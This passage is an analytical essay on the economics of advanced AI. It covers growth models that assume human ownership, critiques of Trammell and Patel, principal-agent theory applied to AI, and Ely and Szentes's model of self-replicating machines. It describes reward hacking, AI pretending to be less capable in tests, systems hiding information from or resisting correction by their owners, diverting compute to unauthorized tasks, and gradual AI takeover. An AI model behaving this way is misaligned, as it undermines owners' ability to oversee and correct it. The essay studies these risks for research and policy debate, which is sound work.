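where A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, δ is the fraction that wears out, ρ is the household's impatience and η measures how strongly it prefers to keep consumption even over time. With η = 2, an impatience of 4 percent a year gives the 18 percent, while an impatience of 20 percent gives only 10 percent from identical machines.

Households do the saving even in models of runaway growth. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data and capital let machines take over more and more tasks until household labor contributes almost nothing to production, and output can become infinite in finite time. The economy's path must still satisfy a household's budget constraint, so the household does all of the saving behind this growth.

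*GATE* (2025), a simulation from the research organization Epoch AI, concentrates control further by replacing markets with a benevolent "social planner". The planner decides how much society saves and how to divide investment among computing hardware, AI research and other capital to maximize the present value of a representative household's consumption. Epoch AI chose this setup to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work. Users can make the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation takes, or make it undervalue the wider benefits of research, but it still allocates the compute.

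The welfare assumption affects what economists mean when they call an outcome good. Korinek and Suh describe their equilibrium as "first-best" because it has no market imperfections, so nobody could make the household better off with the given technology. The term can't cover anyone else's interests, because the model includes only the household's welfare.

Economists can drop one of these assumptions and keep the rest. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to a task the owner never authorized. The owner knows what the agents value but can't dictate how they use the capacity. People still own every firm, do all the consuming and decide how much capacity to install. In the basic version, the agents have their own aims but take prices as given and don't try to move the market.

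Proposals for sharing the gains from AI also make political assumptions. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) recommends giving a small share of the output from AGI to workers whose labor has lost its market value. This would cost little if output were growing fast, but it requires a government able and willing to collect that share. Alex Imas, an economist who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, said of his and Trammell's work in a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Patel, "We don't have any political economy in any of our models."

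### A test case: *Capital in the 22nd Century*

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) applies Thomas Piketty's theory of inequality to a fully automated economy. Piketty, a French economist, argued in 2013 that without strong redistribution, wealth becomes more concentrated from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. Because machines needed workers, the return on capital fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated more capital. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates that supports this view, at least for the United States. But they argue that once machines no longer need workers, accumulating capital stops lowering its return and raising wages, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines.

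They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Stocks are even more concentrated. The richest 1 percent of households hold 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half hold 1 percent. If the 95 units of capital income in the earlier example were distributed like stocks, the poorest half of the population would get about one unit.

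Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push the Gini coefficient for income to around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the coefficient to keep rising because rich investors can invest in private companies that others can't.

New entrepreneurs have often overtaken old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel say this will end when the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". This pushes the convention of treating AI as capital close to its limit, because the AI systems found companies and choose investments but are still owned like any other machine. In a footnote, they describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs compete with one another. People vote and choose what to consume but make no decisions about production,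 so they control it only through the state's ownership and their votes.

Trammell and Patel's main policy conclusion is a steeply progressive tax on capital. It would have to be global, or close to it, because robot factories can relocate to wherever taxes are low. They accept that it would slow growth. They particularly favor taxing large inheritances, which should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital because people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending. In January 2026 they added that, in a simple AK economy, a flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone equally, would avoid the inefficiency, though capital itself would still eventually become completely concentrated.

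All of these taxes depend on a government that people control, and a tax on human owners also depends on people owning the capital. If AI owned half the capital in the example, that tax could apply to only 47.5 of the 95 units of capital income. Trammell and Patel discuss whether democracy would survive, and suggest that people might keep some political leverage through their ability to cause destruction even after they are no longer needed for production. But they don't discuss whether the AI entrepreneurs would remain property.

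### Kulveit's criticism and the replies

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised the question of human control in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects AI systems to end up owning most capital, and cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which argues that fast technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital and that AI will be better than people at spotting them. He added that people control the state partly because its officials and soldiers are people, and that automation would weaken this control around the same time as it reduced the labor share.

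In February 2026 Kulveit widened the criticism to most economic writing about AGI. He described an economic model as a projection of a complicated world onto perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. He thinks the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is choosing what to project. Economists made those choices for an economy in which only people own things, and in his view they may not suit advanced AI.

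He asked modelers to state whether AIs are agents, how the model treats AI consumption, whether AIs own capital, and what system of government goes with the economy they describe. Trammell and Patel's essay implies fairly clear answers. Its AIs make decisions but have no aims that conflict with their owners'. They consume nothing for themselves and own nothing. The government is a democracy that can tax the richest people in the world.

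Kulveit also tried to show how quickly uncertainty grows as a conclusion relies on more assumptions. If a conclusion depends on ten assumptions, each 60 percent likely to hold, the probability that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation requires the assumptions to be independent, and they probably aren't. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, for example, then human ownership, working courts and effective taxes all become more likely together. If the ten assumptions always held or failed together, the probability would be 60 percent. Kulveit later put the odds that the central assumptions hold at very roughly one in a hundred for Trammell and Patel and one in a thousand for Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, but didn't show how he arrived at either figure.

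One commenter on Kulveit's essay asked which conclusions fail once AI systems can consume or change what people want, and suggested that predictions of explosive growth and a shrinking labor share still hold. This is largely correct. The cap that machines put on wages, for example, is the same no matter who owns the machines. Predictions of growth rates are less certain, because an AI that owns capital might save more or less than a household would. Predictions about people's income and welfare depend directly on ownership, as do most of the policy proposals.

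Another commenter thought it would be enough for the author to add a disclaimer that the analysis assumes AI is aligned and today's institutions survive. Kulveit answered with a hypothetical in which a rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge, because people would be less reliable guardians of the mission. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests its income. The philanthropist may later have second thoughts, but by then no person can redirect the money. People neither receive the income nor control it, although the AI systems have done exactly what the founder asked. Enough foundations like this could bring the human share of capital close to zero.

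The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, listed the essay's premises and marked several as implicit, including that people remain the main holders of capital, that they can still invest sensibly when AI far outthinks them, and that the law respects property claims of any size. He agreed that extreme inequality follows from those premises, calling it "basic math", but objected that the world they describe wouldn't last. Ben Thompson made a similar point in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finding it odd that AI could become so capable and still be subject to human control and to property law as people understood it in 2025.

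The economist Brian Albrecht, by contrast, accepted human ownership and disputed the economics. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that capital can outgrow labor forever only if its return always stays above a hurdle, which is the rate at which capital loses value plus the return that savers demand for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, every additional machine must earn at least 33 percent a year, however many machines there already are. (Much of that loss comes from better hardware arriving, which also makes new investment go further, so the hurdle is probably less of an obstacle than it looks.)

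Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as labor still matters. Savers would build less capital until their after-tax return recovered, and wages would fall because workers would have less equipment. In this argument too, human savers decide how much capital exists. If AI systems owned part of it, the effect of the tax would also depend on how patient those systems were.

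### What follows from assuming control

A model that assumes human control can support only conditional claims. Suppose an analysis convinces a reader that, if people stay in control, there is a 90 percent chance that inequality among them will widen. If the reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people stay in control, the chance of both is 45 percent. Better growth equations might change the 90 percent estimate, but they have no bearing on whether people stay in control.

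The model also provides no evidence that control will fail. A critic who finds a hidden assumption has shown that the conclusion depends on it, but would need other evidence to show that the assumption is false. Adding AI ownership to the equations doesn't provide that evidence. People received 52.5 in the earlier example because it gave AI half the capital, and a different fraction would have changed the result. To estimate the fraction, an economist would have to know what AI systems pursue, how well owners can supervise them and what the law will let AI systems own.

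Economists can fairly reply that every model has to hold something fixed. Economists who study rents assume that courts enforce leases, and their studies would be worse if they also tried to explain where courts come from. Holding ownership fixed also lets economists isolate other effects. Korinek and Suh could trace the fall in wages to automation because nothing else about the household changed.

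Trammell doesn't treat human control as permanent, even if he assumes it in his models. In the interview with Patel, he said that reserving roles such as legislator and judge for humans seemed transitional to him, because more efficient AI-run political systems would probably outcompete the alternatives. He also considered how GDP would count a self-replicating space probe if the law recognized it as a person that owned itself.

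Kulveit accepts this defense for models whose limits are stated openly. He considers it sound to narrow the question, build a model valid within some domain and mark the assumptions clearly. He also considers it sound, though much harder, to include everything that could reverse the result, including politics and military technology. He objects when an economist builds the narrow model and presents it as a forecast. In his experience this usually happens in summaries and social media posts, which reach more people than the paper and leave out its qualifications, and seldom in the equations themselves.

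Trammell and Patel's essay is partly an exploration of a model and partly a forecast. They write that they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model in an automated world, without trying to cover every other consideration about AGI. But in the subtitle they write that Piketty is "probably right about the future", and when Patel shared the essay with his own readers, he wrote that full automation would probably leave the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". In a narrower version, they would have stated that AI does what its owners want throughout, much as Sytsma did for the Agent World in the RAND study. Because of cases like Kulveit's foundation, they would also have had to state that the owners are people.

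## What changes when AI is a delegate with goals of its own?

Suppose people own every AI system, as the growth models assume, but the systems don't reliably do what their owners want. People are still entitled to all the income, but there may be less of it, or it may come from making the wrong things. Economists have a well-developed theory of this problem for human employees, but disagree about how much of it applies to AI.

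### The principal-agent model

A shop owner hires a manager to run a sales campaign. The campaign succeeds 80 percent of the time if the manager works hard and 40 percent otherwise. Hard work costs the manager the equivalent of $8,000 in time and stress, and an easy job elsewhere would pay $4,000. The owner can see whether the campaign succeeded but not how hard the manager worked, a situation economists call hidden action.

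Because she can't pay for effort directly, the owner offers a bonus b for success, in thousands of dollars. The offer has to meet two conditions:

Incentive constraint (working hard must beat slacking): 0.8b − 8 ≥ 0.4b, so b ≥ 20

Participation constraint (the job must beat the alternative): 0.8b − 8 ≥ 4, so b ≥ 15

A bonus of $15,000 would attract the manager but wouldn't make them work hard, so the owner has to offer $20,000. The manager then earns $16,000 on average, or $8,000 after the cost of the effort, which is $4,000 more than the other job pays. That $4,000 is an agency rent, the extra that a delegate earns because the principal can't see everything. If the owner could observe effort, she would pay a flat $12,000 for hard work and there would be no rent.

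Hidden action can also destroy value. If a success is worth $25,000 to the owner, hard work adds $10,000 on average and costs $8,000, so it is worth doing. But the owner would clear $4,000 by offering the bonus and $6,000 by paying a flat $4,000 for a lazy campaign. She therefore chooses the lazy campaign, and the $2,000 net gain from hard work is lost.

Hidden information causes a similar problem before any work begins. Suppose a repair is worth $30,000 to the owner, and she knows only that it will cost a contractor either $10,000 or $16,000, with equal probability. Her best single offer is $16,000, because a lower one risks losing the repair. A contractor whose cost is $10,000 has no reason to admit it and keeps $6,000 as rent.

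In both examples, delegating can't make the owner worse off on average, because she knows everything the other party might do and makes an offer only if it is worth making. Much of the dispute about AI is about whether that would still be true.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops the comparison between a training reward and an employment contract in detail. A complete contract would specify the delegate's pay for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts fall short because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties also prefer to leave a gap and renegotiate when they know more.

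AI designers face much the same obstacles. They overlook side effects, run out of engineering time, don't know how to teach a system certain things, or plan to revise the reward later. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle a cluster of targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of expecting to write a complete one.

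Contract theory suggests that weaker incentives sometimes work better. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A flat salary may work better, even though it ignores the useful information in test scores. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car might weaken the reward for speed, because a strong one would crowd out courtesy to other drivers.

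Another remedy is to sell the business to the delegate. If the shop manager had savings and didn't mind risk, the owner could charge a fixed fee for the campaign and let the manager keep whatever it earned, which would give the manager every reason to work hard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this for an AI system as using a much broader reward, without transferring any property. The reward for a program that tags photos on a social network might also depend on advertising revenue, staff turnover and bad publicity. A broader reward would reflect more of the program's mistakes but still omit some of what the owner cares about.

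Human contracts work despite their gaps because society fills many of them in. If a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room and someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker on the same terms walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to draw on norms in a similar way. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, since breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgent medical supplies. Today's language models can usually recognize that a vase matters, but that doesn't guarantee they will act on it.

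The contract analogy also leaves out the possibility that an AI system comes out of training with goals that differ from the reward its designers used, whereas an employee who signs a contract has the incentives it creates. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) therefore treats an AI system's preferences as unknown to its designer. Better reward design helps with gaps in the reward but may do little about goals that nobody specified.

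### How much an incomplete reward can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, calculate the damage when an AI system's reward omits something people care about. In their model, people want more of each of several features of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a minimum level. The designer can include only some of the features in the reward, and the AI system keeps increasing that reward for as long as it can.

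If this process converges, every feature missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature the reward includes, and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged.

For example, let a software team divide 100 hours between making a product fast (x) and making it safe (y):

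welfare = √x + √y, with x + y = 100

Because of the square roots, each extra hour helps less than the one before. The best split is 50 hours each, which gives welfare of about 14.1. A delegate rewarded only for x puts all 100 hours into speed, which gives welfare of 10. Suppose the team had been spending 10 hours on speed and 90 on safety. As the delegate shifted hours toward speed, welfare would first rise from 12.6 to 14.1, making the reward look like a success, and then fall to 10.

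The loss is limited here because nobody can spend less than zero hours on safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be as large as one likes under two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of welfare u, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
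- At least one feature missing from the reward has a low enough floor.

Then for any level of welfare, however bad, there is a floor low enough that the system eventually drives welfare to that level or below. This holds for every fixed reward that leaves something out and rises continuously with each feature it includes.

For example, suppose two accounts have balances x and y that add up to 100, and each dollar of debt lowers welfare twice as much as a dollar of savings raises it. An even split gives welfare of 100. A delegate rewarded only for x borrows against y up to the credit limit. If the limit is 1,000, x reaches 1,100 and y falls to −1,000, so welfare is 1,100 − 2,000 = −900. If the limit is a million, welfare is about minus a million. If debt lowered welfare only as much as savings raised it, welfare would stay at 100 however much the delegate borrowed, but the compactness condition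 rules out that case.

These results apply when the reward never changes and the system is powerful enough to maximize it. If the system left the missing features unchanged, gains in its score would be real gains, but designers would struggle to protect features they hadn't thought of. They could also keep revising the reward to favor whatever would help most at the time. The software team, for example, could reward speed until it reached 50 hours and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The system also must not obstruct the revisions.

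A reward can produce the wrong behavior even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a simple case in which the reward is correct except at one useful intermediate state, where the system receives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the system must go a very long time with little reward before it can try again, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate state forever.

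### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists' research on delegation gives little reason to expect disaster. He was answering the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI makes it ever easier to pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or few complaints, while systems that seek influence gradually take control from people.

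Hanson expects agency losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If delegates who produce 100 waste or keep 10, then delegates who produce 1,000 might waste or keep 100, and their principals would still be ten times better off. He noted that economists already model delegates as perfectly rational and usually find modest losses. The research "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". He doubted that a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage a fortune or a kingdom would do worse by choosing a more capable steward. In his view, people who think AI is different should have to show why.

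Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), answered with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III was supposed to protect Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. In the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya, the ten-year-old king Athitayawong lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study delegates who work under courts and police, and that losses stay modest because those institutions punish serious betrayal. A commenter objected that the examples prove little unless child monarchs lost their thrones more often than adult ones did. That is a fair objection to using them as evidence that a wider gap in ability is more dangerous, but it doesn't affect the argument about institutions.

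Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson report in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that Christiano accepted much of the economics. He didn't expect unusually large rents, but he thought ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich over time, and so a powerful competitor to people. People might be wealthier than before in absolute terms, much as Americans may gain from China's growth, yet have less say over the future, and they could lose a great deal in a conflict. Christiano also changed the example of the child so that the danger comes when the neighboring king hires smarter advisers, because the child must then defer more and more to advisers of their own to keep up.

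Carlier and Davidson reviewed research on delegation for its implications for AI and consulted several economists who work on contracts. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the delegate. Hanson had earlier told Christiano that existing models of this kind show no huge increase in rents. Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can change the conclusions, so results about salespeople or executives may not apply to AI. Rents also measure only what the delegate takes while doing the job. If an employee uses an honestly earned salary to buy a gun and later shoots the employer, this doesn't count as an agency loss in the model.

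Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the delegate. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it would be easy to write a model without this assumption. A principal might reward an AI system for removing carbon dioxide from the air without realizing that one way to do it would kill everyone. In such a model, the principal would end up rewarding the AI for causing a catastrophe. Garrett suggested that economists rarely publish such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the setup. Hanson thought this explanation was too generous to the critics, since real employers overlook things all the time and economists would have reason to model these oversights if they explained much.

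Hanson is right that agency theory doesn't predict exploding losses. But if a model assumes that the principal foresees every possible action and can decline to delegate, delegation can't make the principal worse off on average. The modest losses in such a model are therefore weak evidence about a principal who doesn't foresee everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get unlimited losses from the opposite assumption, that nobody ever revises the reward or turns the system off. Which model is closer to the truth depends on how soon owners would notice a problem and whether they could still act.

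Hanson had also asked for a concrete model in which smarter delegates cause larger losses. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes how one might work. A weak system gains most by doing the job, but above some level of ability, it may gain more by manipulating the evaluation. Over some range of ability, the principal could then be worse off with a more capable system, even though the system's objective never changed. This conjecture rests on another conjecture, so it doesn't fully provide the model Hanson asked for.

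Bergemann and colleagues find that the value of testing AI systems depends on how ability and misalignment are related. In one of their examples, a system can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more capable. If more capable systems are better aligned, tests let the designer do as well as if she knew each system's ability and goals. If they are worse aligned, testing is useless, and the designer can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

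### Which premises carry over to AI

A shop manager wants money, dislikes some of the work and can quit. An AI system has no other job to go to, so the participation constraint no longer applies. Hadfield and Koh note that developers can also try to build systems with no inclination to shirk.

The incentive constraint remains, but satisfying it may cost nothing. The shop owner had to give up $16,000 on average to get hard work. A training reward is a number, and Bergemann and colleagues point out that a designer can raise it without spending money. The rent in the shop example exists because bonuses are expensive, so it might disappear in training. The designer would still have to make sure that the reward went to the right behavior.

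After training, it is less clear what would count as a reward for an AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 1976 analysis by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who divided agency costs into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the delegate spends to show it is reliable, and the loss that remains despite both. With AI, this remaining loss can arise without any conflict of interest. A customer service system told to resolve requests quickly may close them unresolved, and a purchasing system may rely on a vendor's web page that the system's owner never sees. Incentive pay doesn't help in such cases, so the owner has to decide what the system may do without asking. Wider permissions save the owner review time but let more things go wrong.

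Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take the place of wages. An AI system's rent would then be the computing power it used for its own purposes. The delegate in Pinter's model roughly fits this description. It draws no wage but values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorized task, so it diverts capacity to that task until one more unit would be worth the same to it in either use. Whether such rents could build up depends on the system, since a program that shuts down after each job and keeps nothing can't save.

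Copying weakens the delegate's bargaining position because an unhappy owner can start a new copy or hold an auction among rival systems. Carlier and Davidson expect such competition to limit rents. It would limit them less if the rivals were copies with the same hidden goals, and Hanson himself says that agency problems get worse when delegates can coordinate easily.

Copies can also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 shops has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure this month. If the managers are different people who fail independently, about ten shops will fail. If the managers are all copies with the same flaw, there may be a 99 percent chance that none fail and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The average is ten in both cases, but an economy can absorb ten failures far more easily than a thousand. Hadfield and Koh cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading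 probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

The biggest advantage that owners of AI have over employers is retraining, since an employer can change a manager's pay but not what the manager wants. If owners can spot a wrong goal and replace it, misalignment becomes more like a fault they can repair. But a system that pursues its current goal and expects its owner to change it has a reason to hide information or resist. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to renegotiating a contract, where the party that benefits from the old terms has to be bought out. They suggest that uncertainty may help, because a system that isn't sure what its owner wants has a reason to welcome correction. In contract theory, an owner's legal right to overrule a delegate is also of little use without the information needed to exercise it.

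### Markets and firms full of delegates

Most of this theory concerns one principal and one delegate. Hadfield and Koh list questions that arise when AI agents trade with one another across a whole economy.

Producers normally learn from prices what people want, because people buy more of what they value. If AI agents do the shopping and misjudge their owners' tastes, they may buy the wrong things, and prices may also stop reflecting what people want. In a large market, prices stay accurate if the agents' mistakes are independent and average out. Suppose 1,000 households each want five loaves of bread a week. If half of their agents buy four and half buy six, bakers still sell 5,000 loaves. If every agent runs on the same model and buys six, bakers sell 6,000 and expand, even though households still want only 5,000. The same would happen if a seller found a way to manipulate the agents into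 buying more.

An AI shopping agent that departs from its owner's preferences can also benefit its owner. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Yifan Dai and Koh in which such departures push sellers to lower their prices, and consumers can be better off even after accounting for the agent's mistakes. Sellers' pricing algorithms, however, can learn to keep prices high without any agreement to do so, as researchers have found in experiments and in German gasoline retailing.

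Representing a person accurately is harder when many things matter at once. In a model by Annie Liang, AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf and can consider unlimited candidates, but each clone is a slightly inaccurate copy of its owner. When compatibility depends on enough traits, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on their clones. In bargaining, each person would like an agent that is less willing to settle than they are, but if everyone chooses such an agent, deals that would have benefited both sides may fall through.

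The cost of managing people is one reason a single company doesn't produce everything. Firms could grow much larger if AI delegates needed less supervision, but if the delegates' goals were opaque, supervision could become harder and keep firms small. Hadfield and Koh leave open which effect would be stronger.

They also discuss who should have the final say on a decision, citing a model by Zhong in which the last reviewer should be the one with the highest ratio of errors fixed to errors introduced. A person who fixes 60 percent of errors and spoils 2 percent of correct answers has a ratio of 30. An AI system that fixes 80 percent and spoils 4 percent has a ratio of 20, so the person should go last, even though the AI system fixes more errors. Further progress in AI could easily reverse the order. The rule is about honest mistakes, and a firm that suspected its AI system of having other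 goals would have a separate reason to let a person decide.

Liability is unsettled too. Lawmakers could require every AI agent that signs contracts to have a registered person or company that is liable for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and owners use AI agents partly so that they don't have to foresee each step.

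## Can markets keep AI-run production serving people?

A firm that loses money to a badly aligned AI has a reason to replace it. If every firm does this, competition might remove bad AI even though nobody can write a perfect reward. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study whether this works in an economy where AI runs the factories and the factories build more AI. They find that prices can keep such an economy serving people if buyers know exactly what each machine's software will do, but that prices eventually fail to do this if buyers' knowledge is even slightly inexact.

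### Machines that build machines

The economy makes output from hardware and electricity:

Y = F(H, E)

H is the stock of hardware and E is electricity, whose supply is fixed at 1. Output can become consumption goods or new hardware. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so H units of output must go into replacing it, and people can consume the rest, F(H, 1) − H. With electricity fixed, extra hardware adds less and less output, so consumption is highest when one more unit adds exactly one unit of output, just enough to replace itself:

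F₁(H, 1) = 1

where F₁ is the marginal product of hardware. As an example, let F(H, E) = 4HE/(H + E). The best stock is then one unit of hardware, which yields two units of output, one for replacement and one for people. With three units of hardware, output is three and replacement takes all of it.

The model now adds AI software to the hardware. Each firm runs one such machine and chooses how much electricity to give it, but the software splits the output. The first h units become new machines, where h is a number set by the software, and anything left over becomes consumption goods. The machine also copies its software onto every machine it builds, so its descendants have the same h. The efficient value of h is 1, at which each machine replaces itself once and makes consumption goods with the remaining output.

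In the growth models, the household decides how much to invest. Here the software decides, but people still own the firms and the electricity, and they can unplug any machine. The machines own nothing and have no hostile intent. A machine with h = 1.02 might differ from the others only by a small error in its code. It builds 2 percent more machines than it should, and they all inherit the error. If nothing limits them, the ratio of its descendants to efficient machines grows about sevenfold in 100 generations (1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2). After 1,000 generations, a line that began as one machine in a million would outnumber the rest by about 400 to 1.

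### What prices can do

Ely and Szentes study competitive equilibria, in which firms and consumers take prices as given and every market clears. They call an equilibrium stable if a few altered machines can't outgrow the rest.

Suppose buyers understand the software perfectly, so that machines with different values of h can sell at different prices. In the example, an efficient firm pays 1 for its machine and 1 for electricity, and it earns 2 by selling one new machine and one consumption good. With the same electricity, a machine with h = 1.5 makes 1.5 new machines and half a consumption good. If the new machines also sold for 1 each, its owner would break even like any other firm, and the type would spread. If the new machines are worthless, its owner earns only 0.5, can't cover the electricity bill and turns the machine off.

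The efficient outcome is therefore stable if the prices of machines that over-reproduce fall far enough. Transparency makes such prices possible but doesn't guarantee them. Charging a price of 1 for every machine is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one.

If the software is a black box, all machines must sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. A machine with h above 1 then makes more copies than its neighbors, and no firm can identify it. The efficient equilibrium still exists, but any such machine can upset it. The other equilibrium is stable, and in the example it has three units of hardware, each receiving a third of a unit of electricity and making one new machine. The factories produce 50% more than before, but none of the output is for people. Electricity and machines both have a price of zero, so people receive nothing from the economy even though they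 own all of it. No new type of machine can take over, because there is no more output for it to claim, and a type that claims less makes fewer copies and dies out.

### Why the penalty is too small

Ely and Szentes consider a third case the most realistic. Buyers can't read the software, but they see a noisy signal of how many machines the seller's machine produced:

signal = machines produced + X

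X is a random error between −a and a. An efficient machine makes one copy, so its signal always lies between 1 − a and 1 + a, and anything higher exposes a deviant. Suppose the market is as harsh as possible and destroys all the offspring of every machine it exposes. A deviant line then multiplies each generation by at least

h · G(1 + a − h)

where h is the number of copies and G gives the probability that the error was low enough to hide the excess. At h = 1 the expression equals 1. Its slope there is 1 − g(a), where g is the probability density of the error. If the density is continuous, it must fall to zero at the edge of its range, so g(a) = 0 and the slope is 1. A machine that slightly exceeds one copy therefore spreads.

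This is because only an error very near the top of its range can expose a small excess, and such errors are rare. The table assumes that a is 0.1 and that the density falls linearly from its peak at zero to nothing at either end.

| Excess copies | Chance of exposure | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

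Halving the excess halves the reproductive advantage but cuts the chance of exposure by three quarters. So the market stops large deviations from spreading, barely stops the 2 percent deviation described earlier, and fails to stop smaller ones. Better monitoring lowers the size below which deviations spread, but never to zero, so Ely and Szentes conclude that under any imperfect monitoring of this kind, the only stable equilibrium has no human consumption.

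### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with a 1 percent excess would face a 5 percent chance of exposure, and its line would shrink. But real measurement errors usually tail off gradually, so a continuous density is a reasonable assumption.

A bigger omission is that the model leaves out recalls. Its buyers pay full price for any machine whose signal is consistent with efficiency, since they believe every machine on the market is efficient. A regulator could be stricter. In the example, scrapping every machine with a signal above 1.08, instead of 1.1, would destroy 2 percent of the efficient machines, but machines with a 1 percent excess would then decline by about 1.6 percent a generation relative to the efficient ones. No firm would scrap these machines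 on its own, because a machine with a signal of 1.09 is almost certainly fine. Firms would do so only if a rule required it or if they were liable for the harm their machines' descendants cause.

Buyers also judge each machine by a single noisy signal. If manufacturers recorded which machine built which, inspectors could average the signals over a whole line of descent. A 1 percent excess that is invisible in one machine would be obvious in the average of 10,000, so a line would become easier to detect as it grew.

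Inheritance is perhaps the most doubtful assumption. Ely and Szentes give robots that build robots as a literal example and the use of AI to train AI as a current one. But a factory could install software from a verified master copy instead of letting each machine copy its own, so a faulty machine would not pass on its faults. The assumption is more plausible for AI that helps design its successors, because there may be no correct master copy to compare them with.

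The theorem also covers only where the economy can settle in the long run, not how it gets there or how many years a generation lasts. In the example, the fastest-spreading deviants gain about 0.5 percent a generation and take around 140 generations to double their numbers relative to the rest. Making the signal ten times as precise raises that doubling time a hundredfold, to almost 14,000 generations. If a generation of machines lasts five years, both doubling times are too long to worry about, but software that copied itself every hour would complete 14,000 generations in under two years.

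People in the model also have no other way to produce anything. Restrepo's workers could retreat to a zone without AGI, but Ely and Szentes leave out labor, and their consumers keep supplying electricity even when its price is zero. Real people would presumably cut off the electricity long before their consumption reached zero, if they still could.

The result is best read as a warning about relying on prices alone. It shows that competition doesn't automatically correct small, inherited errors, but ordinary quality control could largely correct them.

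### Natural selection or breeding?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) makes the broader argument that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and that this competition will favor selfish systems that seek power. Ely and Szentes note that the machines in their own model do not compete with people but assist them in production, and that people lose out anyway.

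In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks that selection need not produce selfishness. Natural selection in the minimal sense requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more offspring than others and that offspring resemble their parents. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, and it has made many breeds meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to build, release and retire, so Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated so far. Engineers also redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from competitors, so traits have less chance to build up along a line of descent.

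Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI may be unsafe, since people breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

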